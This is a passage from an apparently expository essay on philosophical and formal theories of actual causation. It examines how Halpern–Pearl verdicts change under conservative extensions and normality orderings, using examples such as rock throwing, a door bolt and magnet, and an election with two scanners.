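This is conservative because, whatever values $A$ and $X_1$ are set to, $Y_1$ equals $X_1$ when it follows its equation. The second case therefore cannot arise, and the first reduces to $A=X_1=0$, which is the condition in $M_1$.

Under any witness for $A=1$ in $M_2$, the door must open when the magnet is off, which requires $X_1=Y_1=0$. The context fixes $X_1$ at 1, so the witness must set $X_1$ to 0. It can then either let its equation determine $Y_1$ or set $Y_1$ to 0 as well.

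Suppose the witness sets only $X_1$, to 0. With the magnet off, $Y_1$ follows $X_1$ to 0 and the door opens, as required. If the magnet is then turned back on, with $X_1$ kept at 0 and $Y_1$ returned to its actual value of 1, the door still opens because $X_1$ and $Y_1$ differ, so the witness fails.

Suppose instead that the witness sets both $X_1$ and $Y_1$ to 0. The updated definition requires the door to stay shut even if we keep only some of these changes. If we turn the magnet on, keep $Y_1=0$ and let $X_1$ follow its own equation, then $X_1$ is 1. $X_1$ and $Y_1$ differ again, so the door opens. This witness fails too, so $A=1$ is not a cause in $M_2$.

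Halpern's printed proof considers only witnesses that set both variables. It also needs to consider the witness that sets only $X_1$, since this too opens the door when the magnet is off. That witness fails, so the theorem still holds.

$M_3$ adds a variable $X_2$, which is 1 in our context, and one more way for $B$ to be 0, namely $A=X_2=0$. This case never arises if we don't intervene on $X_2$, so $M_3$ agrees with $M_2$ on every setting of the old variables. But $A=1$ is a cause again, because there is a new witness in which we set $X_2$ to 0. Then $B$ is 0 if $A$ is 0, but $B$ is 1 if $A$ is 1, since $X_1$ and $Y_1$ are still both 1 and $X_2$ matters only when $A$ is 0.

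$M_4$ adds $Y_2=X_2$ and gives the new pair the same role that the old pair has in $M_2$, so $A=1$ is again not a cause. The pattern then repeats. In every odd-numbered model, the latest $X$ has no matching $Y$, so there is a witness that uses it. In every even-numbered model, each $X$ has a matching $Y$, and the two arguments given for $M_2$ show that no witness can use any of the pairs.

| Model | Variable added | $B=0$ when | Original | Updated | Modified |
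|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | none | never | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $M_1$ | $X_1$ | $A=X_1=0$ | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $M_2$ | $Y_1=X_1$ | $A=X_1=Y_1=0$, or $A=1$ and $X_1\neq Y_1$ | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $M_3$ | $X_2$ | as in $M_2$, or $A=X_2=0$ | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $M_4$ | $Y_2=X_2$ | for $j=1$ or $j=2$: $A=X_j=Y_j=0$, or $A=1$ and $X_j\neq Y_j$ | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

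We calculated the columns for the original and modified definitions ourselves. Under the original definition, the verdict changes only once. In $M_2$, the witness that sets both $X_1$ and $Y_1$ to 0 succeeds, because the original definition always applies all of a witness's changes together, and $X_1$ and $Y_1$ never differ when both are set to 0. The same witness works in every later model.

### Alternation under the modified definition

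Under the modified definition, $A=1$ is not a cause by itself in any model of the sequence. None of the added variables depends on $A$, so they all stay at 1 when we set $A$ to 0. Freezing them at 1 therefore changes nothing, so $B$ stays at 1.

$A=1$ can be part of a cause without being a cause by itself. In $M_1$, setting both $A$ and $X_1$ to 0 opens the door, but changing only one of them does not, so $A=1\land X_1=1$ is a joint cause.

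In $M_2$, $X_1=1$ is a cause by itself. If we freeze $Y_1$ at 1 and set $X_1$ to 0, $X_1$ and $Y_1$ differ while the magnet is on, and the door opens. Any change that opens the door with the magnet off must include $X_1$, so no joint cause containing $A$ can be minimal, and $A=1$ is no longer part of a joint cause.

In $M_3$, $A=1\land X_2=1$ is a joint cause, because setting both to 0 gives $B=0$ and changing only one of them does not. In $M_4$, freezing $Y_2$ makes $X_2=1$ a cause by itself, and $A$ drops out again. The later models repeat these two steps. (This derivation is ours; Halpern's book *Actual Causality* has a section on the stability of causality and non-causality in its fourth chapter.)

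If we read "part of a cause" as "cause", as Beckers does, the verdict on this sequence is therefore no more settled under the modified definition than under the updated one. Unlike with the updated definition, though, the alternation would end permanently if some extension made $A=1$ a cause by itself.

### A door that someone could build

The variable $Y_1$ is hard to interpret. Under the equation in $M_2$, if the bolt is drawn while $Y_1$ stays at 1, the door opens when the magnet is on and stays shut when it is off. No ordinary lock behaves like that, and one could suspect that the alternation in the verdict depends on equations like this one.

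It does not. The following sequence is our own. It starts from $M_1$, in the same context, and uses only equations with a plain physical meaning. Suppose that the bolt holds the door slightly clear of the magnet, so that the magnet bears the load only when the bolt is drawn. Let $N_1$ be 1 if the magnet is bearing the load:

$$N_1=A\land\neg X_1,\qquad B=X_1\lor N_1.$$

Apart from the variable names, this model is the same as the antidote model with the chemical reaction included. The extension is conservative. The magnet never bore the load, so it is not a cause.

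Next, suppose that the building has a fire panel. When armed, it forces the door open, bolted or not, if it detects no current in the magnet. The panel is currently disarmed, which we write as $X_2=1$:

$$B=(X_1\lor N_1)\land(A\lor X_2).$$

The panel is disarmed, so the second bracket is always 1 and this extension is also conservative. But if the panel had been armed, the door would have stayed shut only with the magnet on, which makes the magnet a cause again. The next model adds a variable $N_2=A\land\neg X_2$, which means that the magnet's current is holding back an armed panel, and replaces $A\lor X_2$ with $X_2\lor N_2$. Since the panel was disarmed, $N_2=0$, and the magnet is not a cause in this model.

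We can continue the sequence by adding more devices. When every $X_j$ has its $N_j$, the magnet can affect the door only through variables that are actually 0, so it is not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw was not. The same reasoning applies under the original definition, so its verdict also alternates on this sequence. Under the modified definition, the verdict on "part of a cause" alternates as before, because holding $N_j$ at 0 makes $X_j=1$ a cause by itself.

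The second sequence also shows more clearly where the unwelcome "yes" verdicts come from. The model with the fire panel but without $N_2$ includes a threat but has no variable for whether the magnet had to counter it. The magnet gets credit for holding back a panel that was disarmed, just as the bodyguard got credit for neutralizing a poison that nobody added. A modeller who always added $X_j$ and $N_j$ together would never reach this verdict, but the definition of a conservative extension doesn't require this, and doing it requires knowing which new variables are threats.

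### Earlier observations about Woodward's definitions

Similar worries predate the theorem. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward defined causes through interventions, and his definitions also refer to a chosen set of variables. They concern general questions, such as whether drinking bottled water causes heart disease, rather than what happened on one occasion.

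*Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) describes Michael Strevens's objection that Woodward's definition of a contributing cause makes causation depend on one's perspective, because the definition mentions a variable set. Woodward replied that $X$ is a cause of $Y$ without qualification if it is a cause relative to at least one variable set. This reply works only if a cause always remains a cause when variables are added to the set, and Strevens denied that it does.

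Strevens's argument depends on what counts as an intervention. An intervention on $X$ must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, and a small variable set may leave out such a route. Suppose an experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also hardens their arteries. Heart disease then rises along with water drinking. Relative to a variable set without the arteries, Strevens claims, the salty food counts as an intervention on water drinking, and bottled water counts as a cause of heart disease. With a variable for the arteries added, the salty food no longer counts as an intervention, so bottled water no longer counts as a cause.

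McCain denies that losing an intervention means losing a cause. One could also reply that salty food was never a proper intervention, since it damaged the arteries whether or not the model had a variable for them. This reply relies on facts about causation that hold independently of any variable set, and Strevens doubted that Woodward could use such facts to define causation without circularity.

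Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* uses a narrower notion from Woodward. A variable $x$ is a direct cause of $z$, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on $x$ would change $z$, or the probability of its values, while interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. Eberhardt notes that $x$ can easily lose this status when a variable is added between $x$ and $z$, since $x$ may then affect $z$ only indirectly.

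His main example shows the opposite. Scientists observe three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, but not two others, $u$ and $v$. When $u=y=1$, the probability that $z=1$ is as follows.

| | $v=1$ | $v=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| $x=0$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For someone who can see $v$, $x$ clearly makes a difference. But $v$ is 1 with probability 0.4, so for someone who can't see it, setting $x$ to 1 gives

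$$0.4\times0.65+0.6\times0.90=0.80,$$

the same as setting $x$ to 0. The other combinations of $u$ and $y$ do not reveal a difference either. Relative to the three observed variables, $x$ is therefore not a direct cause of $z$, and relative to all five it is. No passive observation, and no experiment that sets observed variables independently of their usual causes, could distinguish this system from one in which $x$ has no direct effect on $z$. The larger model thus stands to the smaller one much as a conservative extension does.

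Halpern cites Strevens and Eberhardt as precedents and remarks that things can get much worse under the Halpern–Pearl definition. The comparison is fair, but Eberhardt's example requires more coincidence, because its probabilities must cancel exactly. Eberhardt shows that such cancellations have measure zero, so randomly chosen probabilities have no chance of producing one. He also finds that an experimenter can detect the direct effect, even without observing $u$ and $v$, by shifting one of the probabilities governing $y$ from 0.80 to 0.85 instead of fixing $y$. The sequence $M_0,M_1,M_2,\dots$ needs no cancellation, only that each new $X$ has a value at which it makes no difference and takes that value in the actual context.

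### Why Halpern thinks the result harmless

Halpern calls his theorem "somewhat disconcerting". It seems odd that our view of the cause should keep changing if closer inspection reveals nothing that conflicts with what we already believed about the old variables. But he denies that this is a problem, because judgements about causes should change as we learn more. A child may first believe that throwing a rock at a bottle shatters it, later realize that the rock has to hit the bottle, and then learn about other things that matter.

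The example supports less than it appears to, because a verdict changes in the way the theorem describes only when the situation also includes something like Billy's rock. When only one person throws, the throw is a but-for cause. It remains one if the child adds a variable for the hit between the throw and the shattering, because but-for causes remain but-for causes in every conservative extension. If the child instead discovers that a thrown rock can miss, the old model was wrong about what follows from a throw, so the new model isn't a conservative extension of it.

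Halpern mainly argues that in practice the verdict soon stops changing. Few new features should matter to whether the bottle shatters. Most features we could still discover are almost certainly irrelevant except in highly abnormal circumstances, because we would probably have noticed relevant ones sooner. The theorem depends on such circumstances, since each new $X$ must take the value 0 for $A=1$ to count as a cause.

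This assumes that people notice features roughly in order of importance, and Halpern offers no evidence for it. It may hold for rocks and bottles, which everyone has handled, but it is doubtful for an accident investigation. Investigators often look for safeguards that hardly ever come into play, and they could well discover a disarmed fire panel late.

The argument also assumes that a feature which matters only in abnormal circumstances will not affect the verdict. The updated definition does not ensure this, because it allows any witness, however far-fetched the contingency. The modeller has to either leave such variables out or use a normality ordering to exclude the witnesses that depend on them.

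Leaving such variables out takes judgement, because there is no limit to how many could be added and the equations for them can be true. Halpern observes that his construction works for any two events that both occurred and whose variables are independent. Let $A=1$ mean that someone in the next room sneezed, and let $X_1=1$ mean that nobody has installed a device that opens the door unless someone sneezes (the example is our own). No such device exists, but if one had been installed and nobody had sneezed, the door would have opened. In a model with these two variables and one for the door, the updated definition counts the sneeze as a cause of the door's staying shut. Nobody would add $X_1$ when trying to explain why the door stayed shut, but someone who wanted the sneeze to count as a cause could add it without making any false claim about the door.

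## An election with two scanners: what normality does and does not stabilise

The sneeze in the next room counted as a cause of the door's staying shut because the witness included a device that nobody had installed. A normality ordering, which ranks worlds by how typical they are, can exclude that witness because a door that opens unless someone sneezes is atypical. Halpern proves that, under the updated definition with witnesses restricted in this way, a single event that is not a cause remains a non-cause no matter which variables a modeller conservatively adds, provided that the ordering meets a demanding condition on how it treats the new variables.

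### Two requirements on the larger model

A witness now counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one, which is the requirement that *Graded Causation and Defaults* added to the first condition of AC2. A larger model therefore needs an ordering $\succeq'$ of its own worlds, and that ordering should not quietly revise the old one, $\succeq$. Halpern's condition CE prevents this. For every context $\vec u$ and every setting $\vec w$ of any selection $\vec W$ of old variables,

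$$s_{\vec W=\vec w,\vec u}\succeq s_{\vec u}\quad\text{if and only if}\quad s_{\vec W=\vec w,\vec u}\succeq' s_{\vec u}.$$

The worlds on the left belong to the old model, and those on the right are the corresponding worlds of the new one, in which the added variables follow their equations. Without CE, a modeller could turn the antidote into a cause by adding an idle variable to the antidote story while declaring poisoned coffee normal. Halpern also considers a stronger condition reasonable, which would preserve the comparison between any two worlds reached by setting old variables, but his results don't need it.

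The other requirement concerns the new variables. Take a world $s$ and a variable $V$, and work out what $V$'s equation gives in context $\vec u$ when every other endogenous variable has its value from $s$. If $V$ has a different value in $s$, then $V$ departs from its equation there. The model respects the equations for $V$ in context $\vec u$ if

$$s\not\succeq s_{\vec u}\ \text{ for every world } s \text{ in which } V \text{ departs from its equation}.$$

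In the sneeze example, the context fixes $X_1$ at 1, which means that nobody has installed the device, so every world with $X_1=0$ is a departure. If the model respects the equation for $X_1$, no such world is at least as normal as the actual one, however ordinary the rest of it is. A departing world need not rank below the actual world, because the two can instead be incomparable.

### Why a new variable cannot create a cause

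Suppose that an event $\vec X=\vec x$, single or joint, is not a cause of $\varphi$ in $M$, and that $M'$ is a conservative extension of $M$ that satisfies CE and respects the equations for all the new variables. Then, by Theorem 6.3, either $\vec X=\vec x$ is still not a cause of $\varphi$ in $M'$, or some smaller part of it was already a cause of $\varphi$ in $M$.

To make the proof easier to follow, we set minimality aside and say that an event qualifies in a model if it satisfies AC1 and AC2, including the normality requirement. Halpern's argument, slightly rearranged here, shows that an event described by old variables can qualify in $M'$ only if it qualifies in $M$.

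Suppose that the event qualifies in $M'$ with a witness that sets some old variables and some new ones. The witness world is at least as normal as the actual world, so every new variable obeys its equation there. The new variables would therefore have taken the same values without being set, and dropping them from the witness gives the same world, with the outcome still absent. By Lemma 4.3 the outcome is also absent in $M$, and by CE the corresponding world of $M$ is normal enough. The second condition carries over because in $M'$ the outcome still occurs under every selection of changes and resets, including those that involve only old variables.

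A new variable can therefore create a cause only by departing from its own equation, and the normality ordering excludes the worlds in which it does. So an event can become a cause in $M'$ only if, in $M$, it met every condition except minimality, which it failed because a smaller part of it also met the other conditions.

A single event has no smaller part, so if $X=x$ is not a cause of $\varphi$ in $M$, it is not a cause in $M'$ (Corollary 6.4). Under these assumptions, the magnet that alternated forever never becomes a cause. A single event can still change from cause to non-cause, as Billy's throw did, but it cannot change back.

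For joint events, Corollary 6.5 rules out the sequence yes, no, yes. If each of three successive models extends the one before under the same assumptions, a joint event that is a cause in the first and third is also a cause in the second. It qualifies in the third, so it also qualifies in the second. No smaller part of it qualifies in the second, because that part would then also qualify in the first, and the joint event would not be minimal there.

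The theorem fails for the original definition, whose second condition always applies all of a witness's changes together. In an example of our own, a building has a backup generator ($G=1$), there is no power cut ($P=0$), and the lights are on ($Q=1$). The generator is useless because its fuse blows whenever it has to take over, so the old equation is just $Q=\neg P$. Now add a variable for the blown fuse:

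$$F=G\land P,\qquad Q=\neg P\lor(G\land\neg F).$$

This is a conservative extension. Under the original definition, the generator becomes a cause of the lights being on, with a witness that sets $P$ to 1 and holds $F$ at 0. The witness world has a power cut, no generator and an intact fuse. The fuse's equation also gives an intact fuse in that case, so respecting that equation does not exclude this world. Under the updated definition the witness fails, because when the generator is present and $F$ follows its equation, the fuse blows and the lights go out.

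### The scanner election

The restriction to single events in Corollary 6.4 is necessary. Halpern shows this with an election, adapted from an earlier example in which a cause under the updated definition has two parts. A voter, $A$, votes for a candidate ($A=1$). Two optical scanners, $B$ and $C$, record the vote, and $D$ combines their outputs:

$$B=A,\qquad C=A,\qquad D=B\land C,\qquad WIN=A\lor B\lor D.$$

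All the variables equal 1, and all worlds are equally normal. The vote is a but-for cause of the win, because without it neither scanner would have recorded anything.

$B=1$ is a cause because, with $A$ set to 0, the candidate wins when $B$ is 1 and loses when $B$ is 0. $C=1$ is not a cause, since with $A$ at 0 the first scanner is also at 0, and $C$ alone can't make $D$ equal to 1. The joint event $B=1\land C=1$ meets the other conditions for a cause, but it is not minimal, so it is not a cause either.

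The first extension adds

$$D'=B\land\neg A,\qquad WIN=A\lor D'\lor D.$$

We can read $D'=1$ as "scanner $B$ records a vote that $A$ never cast". (Halpern calls $D'$ exogenous at one point, apparently by mistake, since it has an equation in terms of $A$ and $B$.) For every setting of the old variables, $A\lor(B\land\neg A)\lor D$ equals $A\lor B\lor D$, so the extension is conservative. Halpern treats all worlds that obey the equation for $D'$ as equally normal, and all others as less normal, so the model also satisfies CE and respects the equation for $D'$.

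$D'$ is actually 0, and it now prevents $B=1$ from being a cause, just as $BH$ did for Billy's throw. With $A$ at 0 and $D'$ reset to 0, a vote recorded by scanner $B$ no longer wins the election, because $C$ and $D$ are both 0. Together, the two scanners still determine the outcome when $A$ is 0. The candidate loses if both are 0. If both are 1, then $D$ is 1 and the candidate wins even if we reset $D'$ to 0. Neither $B=1$ nor $C=1$ is a cause alone, so $B=1\land C=1$ is now minimal and becomes a cause.

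The second extension treats the other route in the same way:

$$D''=D\land\neg A,\qquad WIN=A\lor D'\lor D''.$$

Both $D'$ and $D''$ are actually 0. Any witness for the scanners must set $A$ to 0. The candidate then loses when $D'$ and $D''$ are 0, whatever the scanners recorded, so the joint event is no longer a cause.

| Updated definition with normality | $B=1$ | $C=1$ | $B=1\land C=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
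| No added variable | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $D'$ added | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| $D'$ and $D''$ added | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

The joint event's verdict goes from no to yes and back to no, which is the most changes that Corollary 6.5 allows. From the start, the joint event met every condition for being a cause except minimality, because $B=1$ was enough by itself. It became a cause when $B=1$ stopped being enough.

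The verdict on $C=1$ is more troubling for anyone who treats "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause". The second scanner's record is not part of any cause in the first model, becomes part of one when we add $D'$, and stops being part of one when we add $D''$. On that reading, Corollary 6.4 does not stabilise even single non-causes. The changes must eventually end, though (our own observation). The first model has finitely many variables and values, so only finitely many events built from them can qualify, and under Halpern's assumptions that list only shrinks as the model grows.

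By our own calculation, the other two definitions give different results for the election. Under the modified definition, nothing about the scanners is ever a cause, because $A$ stays at 1 unless we change it as part of the cause, and $A=1$ is a cause by itself. Under the original definition, $B=1$ is still a cause after we add $D'$, with a witness that sets $A$ to 0 and holds $C$ at 1. It stops being a cause only when we add $D''$.

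### When the new variable is the unusual one

Halpern admits that respecting the equations is a strong assumption. Worlds assign values only to endogenous variables, so the ordering generally takes no account of the context. When Suzy and Billy both throw, a world in which neither throws violates the equations for their throws in that context, but it is not abnormal for two children not to throw rocks. Respecting a variable's equation means claiming that, for that variable, what happened is what normally happens.

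His defence is that unmentioned variables usually have their expected values, which is why nobody noticed them. He illustrates this with a series of potential assassins in the antidote story. The $n$th assassin has a variable with three values: 0 if he is present and poisons the coffee, 1 if he is present and refrains, and 2 if he is absent. Each new variable adds a world in which the antidote would have saved the victim, so without a normality ordering the antidote keeps becoming a cause or part of one. But assassins are normally absent, so a world in which one turns up with poison is less normal than the actual world.

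This is convincing for assassins and sneeze-operated doors. It is much less so when the modeller adds a variable precisely because something unusual has come to light. Suppose that an investigator of the disjunctive fire knows only about the match (the example is our own). Her model leaves the lightning in the context, as the first component of $(i,j)$:

$$MD=j,\qquad FF=i\lor MD.$$

In the context $(1,1)$, the forest burns with or without the match, so the match is not a cause under any definition. The modeller then finds a tree split by lightning and adds a variable for lightning, $L=i$, with $FF=L\lor MD$. This extension is conservative. A forest with neither lightning nor a lit match is more normal than the actual one, so the witness that sets $L$ to 0 counts, and the match becomes a cause despite the normality ordering. This doesn't contradict Corollary 6.4, because lightning is abnormal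 and the ordering does not respect the equation for $L$. The change in verdict also seems right.

She could insist on an ordering that respects the equation for $L$, but then the lightning would not be a cause of the conjunctive fire, even though it is a but-for cause as soon as the model includes it. Every witness for $L=1$ has to set $L$ to 0 in a context that fixes it at 1, so the ordering would exclude them all. By the same reasoning (again our own derivation), an added variable that the context alone determines can never be a cause by itself if the ordering respects its equation.

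Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, discuss a case where that result is welcome. A camper's match could not have started a fire without oxygen, but Halpern uses normality to deny that the oxygen was a cause, since a world without oxygen is far less normal than ours. Assuming that normality respects the equations for every new variable amounts to treating each one like the oxygen. When an engineer looks for a fault in a machine, this assumption is likely to be false for the component she needs to find, because the last one she adds to the model may well be the one that broke.

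Even where the assumption is plausible, it can block a verdict that we want. Billy leaned on the wobbly shelf as he threw, and a friend would have steadied it if he had not thrown. Suppose the friend is entirely reliable, so worlds in which she fails to step in are abnormal. Billy's throw was not a cause in the fine rock model, so by Corollary 6.4 it is not a cause in the model with the friend either. Yet Billy was the one holding the shelf, and having the friend as a backup should not disqualify his throw. Suzy's throw also had a backup in Billy's rock, and it still counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

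### Suzy loses her witness

Suzy's throw is still a cause under the updated definition. Her witness sets $BT$ to 0, and in the resulting world nobody throws and nothing hits the bottle, as the equations for $SH$ and $BH$ require. Under the modified definition, her witness holds $BH$ at 0 while Billy throws and she does not. Billy never misses, so the equation for $BH$ would make it 1. If the fine model respects that equation, this world doesn't count, and Suzy's throw has no other witness, because the bottle can't stay whole when Billy throws unless $BH$ departs from its equation.

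Suzy's throw is then no longer a cause by itself, so it no longer prevents the joint cause from being minimal. In the world where neither throws, $SH$ and $BH$ follow their equations and the bottle doesn't break. If that world is at least as normal as the actual one, $ST=1\land BT=1$ is a minimal cause, as it was in the coarse model.

| Fine model, both throw | $ST=1$ | $BT=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Updated, ordering respects $SH$ and $BH$ | cause | not a cause |
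| Modified, no ordering | cause | not a cause |
| Modified, ordering respects $SH$ and $BH$ | part of a cause | part of a cause |

The result holds beyond the rock example. Under the modified definition, Halpern's two requirements guarantee that no conservative extension changes the verdict on any event described by old variables, single or joint (the derivation is our own). An event that qualifies in the larger model also qualifies in the smaller one, by the argument for Theorem 6.3, and a witness in the smaller model remains a witness in the larger one, by Lemma 4.3 and CE. The same events therefore qualify in both models, and the same ones are minimal. The verdicts are stable only because the requirements leave the added variables unable to affect them.

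The updated definition avoids this problem because it requires only the witness world to be normal. To rule out Billy as a cause, we set $ST$ to 0, let Billy throw, and reset $BH$ to 0. This produces the same world that Suzy needed as a witness under the modified definition, but the updated definition uses it to test the second condition, which has no normality requirement.

Halpern himself raises the problem for Suzy in his book. If we declare it abnormal for Billy to throw alone and miss, he writes, the two throws together become the cause, "which seems inappropriate". He answers that such a world "does not seem so abnormal", even though Billy would not miss in the context of the story. Rosenberg and Glymour object that Billy's accuracy is the essential feature of the example, and accuse Halpern of choosing the ordering to save the verdict.

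His answer has some merit, since the ordering generally does not depend on the context and children do often miss bottles. But someone who gives it can't also claim that the fine model respects the equation for $BH$. The answer also does not carry over to Spohn's switch, where the modified definition's witness for the switch position holds $D$ at 0 with battery $A$ connected. Halpern interpreted that setting as a faulty connection, and faulty connections are abnormal by any ordinary standard. If the ordering excludes them, the disconnected battery is again part of a cause.

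Halpern has two other ways of using normality. One is to grade causes by their most normal witness instead of excluding any witnesses. He uses it to handle the case of a gardener who waters her plants as usual. A world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so the exclusion rule implies that her watering did not cause the plants to survive. Rosenberg and Glymour argue that grading also fails for Suzy, because the most normal witness is the world where nobody throws, which belongs to the joint cause. That seems to be a mistake if we apply AC3 before grading. Without the exclusion, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, so the pair is not a cause and has no grade to compare with hers. But grading gives up the stability results, because every far-fetched witness counts again. Under the updated definition, the sneeze becomes a cause of the door's staying shut, though a poor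 one.

The other is to rank contexts instead of worlds. According to the reviewers, the most normal context in which the witness's conditions hold must be at least as normal as the actual context. By our own check, which the review does not mention, this condition admits Suzy's witness. It needs only $ST=0$, $BH=0$ and an unbroken bottle, which all hold in a context where neither child throws. Spohn's switch also comes out right, because in one context the switch is at 0 and there is no battery at $A$. The condition excludes the witness for Billy on the shelf, which requires him not to throw and the friend not to step in, because no context of that model produces both.

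## Rules for choosing variables, and definitions meant to ignore inessential ones

A normality ordering rules out some witnesses but doesn't change which variables are in the model. Philosophers have also tried restricting which variables a modeller may add or omit, and changing the definition of actual causation so that unimportant variables never affect the verdict.

### Halpern and Hitchcock's rules

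In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock propose rules for choosing variables, with the updated definition in mind. For example, a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident has to justify her model, and her opponent has to know which objections to it are legitimate. Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect the rules to single out one correct model.

For preemption, they keep Halpern and Pearl's rule that some variable must differ in value depending on which event was the cause, and in the rock-throwing example they name $BH$ as that variable. But other variables also satisfy the rule (these checks are our own). $SH$ does, although adding it alone changed none of the coarse model's verdicts. A single variable $H$ also does if it is 0 when neither rock hits, 1 when Suzy's hits and 2 when Billy's hits, with $BS=1$ whenever $H\neq0$. Billy's throw is still a cause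 in that model under the updated definition, because if Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters exactly when Billy throws, and returning $H$ to its actual value of 1 can only make the bottle shatter. To rule out Billy's throw as a cause, the model needs a separate variable on the path from his throw to the bottle.

A second rule is that different variables must not stand for logically related events. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be separate variables, because no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it. Conversely, the values of a single variable must be mutually exclusive. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to reject a two-valued variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, since both rocks could hit, or neither. In a model with this variable, the bottle shatters whichever value the variable takes, so Suzy's throw is not a cause.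 The hits therefore need separate variables if the model includes them, but the rule allows a modeller to leave them out.

The ban on logical relations excludes very little in the alternating chain. $X_1$ stands for the bolt, which is separate from the magnet. $Y_1$ copies $X_1$, so the rule bars $Y_1$ if it is another name for the bolt's position, but not if it is the reading of a sensor on the bolt. The version with the fire panel satisfies the rule because someone could install and break each device separately. The rule therefore doesn't end the alternation.

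Other rules concern variables' ranges and times. Suppose a stuck door opens only if the homeowner gives it a hard push. We can model this with a variable that has two values, one for a hard push and one for no push. If we add a variable for a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the push variable needs a third value for a gentle push. Because the range of an existing variable has changed, Lemma 4.3 no longer guarantees that the old verdicts remain the same, even for but-for causes.

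Variables sometimes need to specify times. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and his campfire will burn it down if he goes. With one undated variable for the fire, the equations are circular and have no solution, so fires in May and June need separate variables. The fine rock model breaks this rule because $BS$ has no date. Billy's rock misses because the bottle has already shattered, but in the model $BH$ influences $BS$ and not the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge this in a footnote and point to the model with clock times, which gives the same verdicts.

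### Stability and the number of paths

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the stability of the verdict to test whether a model is sufficient. They imagine a sequence of models, each adding a variable to the one before. If the verdict alternates along the sequence, a lawyer should be able to object to anyone who relies on, say, the seventh model. If the verdict stops changing at some model, that is a strong reason to accept that model as sufficient.

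The test is hard to apply because a given model belongs to many sequences. If irrelevant variables are added endlessly to the fine rock model, the verdict settles on Billy not being a cause, but if they are added to the model in which he leans on the wobbly shelf, it settles on his being one. Halpern's alternating construction works for any two independent events that both occurred, so an opponent can always build a sequence in which the verdict for such a pair keeps alternating.

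*Actual causation and the art of modeling* also restricts its sequences to those where fixing the new variable at 1 gives back the old model. By our own check, adding $BH$ to the coarse rock model doesn't satisfy this. With $BH$ fixed at 1 the bottle shatters whatever anyone does, and with $BH$ fixed at 0 it shatters only if Suzy throws. So the test as stated doesn't cover the paper's main example.

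Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that added variables affect the verdicts only if they change the "topology" of the model's directed paths, though they leave a precise characterisation to future work. A directed path is a chain of variables in which each directly influences the next. The disjunctive fire model has two paths into the fire variable, and adding a variable for a small brush fire along one of them would still leave two. The coarse rock model also has two, but the fine model has three, because Suzy's throw now also reaches the bottle through $BH$.

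The conjecture is false in general, though it fits the rock and antidote cases. Under the original definition, the fish doorbell is a counterexample. Adding $AF$, the failed alert, puts a variable on the existing paths from the public and the operator to the lock and creates no new path, yet the public's failure stops being a cause.

A counterexample to the updated definition has to be stranger, and this one is our own. A fan runs ($F=1$) if its switch is on ($K=1$) or the window is shut ($O=0$), so $F=K\lor\neg O$. The switch is on and the window is open. The open window is not a cause of the fan's running, because opening the window can only stop the fan. Now suppose the switch acts through a relay, $R=K$, which also has a position 2 that the switch never puts it in. In positions 0 and 1 the relay affects the fan as the switch did, and in position 2 the fan runs if and only if the window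 is open. The extension is conservative, and there are still two paths into $F$. But the open window is now a cause, because the fan depends on it when $R$ is set to 2, and the fan also runs with the window open when $R$ follows its equation.

### Which possibilities the model takes for granted

The ban on logically related variables depends on what can happen together, and McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that this has no single answer. McDonald is interested in which models are apt, that is, good enough for a theory of causation to draw verdicts about the world from them. An apt model must at least be accurate, which McDonald takes to require three things:

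- the variables are permissible: each has values that exclude each other and cover all the alternatives, and no two variables stand for things that are logically, conceptually or otherwise non-causally dependent;
- the values that the model takes as given are the actual ones;
- the counterfactuals that follow from the equations are true.

We can't check the first and third requirements until we decide which background facts to hold fixed. One of McDonald's examples is a switch that lights one lamp when it is up and another when it is down. If we hold fixed that there is only one piece of copper to close a circuit, the lamps can't both be on, so they must share a variable. If we instead allow for someone adding a second piece, both lamps could be on, so they must have separate variables.

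This applies to $D$ and $E$ in Spohn's switch, which stand for power reaching the bulb from battery $A$ and from battery $B$. If we hold fixed that the switch has a single contact, power can't arrive by both routes, and McDonald's principles require one variable in place of two. Call it $G$, and let it be 0 for no power, 1 for power from $A$ and 2 for power from $B$. The bulb is lit whenever $G\neq0$. By our own calculation, battery $A$ is then a cause under the original and updated definitions. With the switch set to 0, the bulb is lit exactly when $A$ is in place, and with $A$ in place it stays lit if $G$ is returned to its actual value of 2. Under the modified definition, $A$ is again part of a cause.

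The same thing happens in the rock-throwing example. If we hold fixed that Suzy's rock always arrives first when both throw, the two hits exclude each other and must share the variable $H$, which makes Billy's throw a cause again. So the principle requires a separate variable $BH$ if the rocks could arrive together, but rules it out if they couldn't.

McDonald raises a problem for theories that turn verdicts about models into verdicts about the world. Most of them count an event as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. In a story by Carolina Sartorio, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. McDonald adds that the greenhouse is unlocked only while the biscuits are out at the far side of the palace, so he can't do both. With that held fixed, an accurate model can have eating biscuits and watering the plant as the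 two values of one variable, and in that model eating biscuits is a but-for cause of the plant's death. Since one apt model is enough, these theories imply that eating biscuits is a cause of the plant's death in the world.

This is consistent with the result that but-for verdicts survive every conservative extension. Eating biscuits stops being a cause once it has a variable separate from watering, but the second model is not a conservative extension of the first (our own observation). Keeping the Prince from the biscuits saves the plant in the first model but not in the second, because there he could skip the biscuits and still not water the plant. The guarantee for but-for causes holds only between models that make the same assumptions about what is possible.

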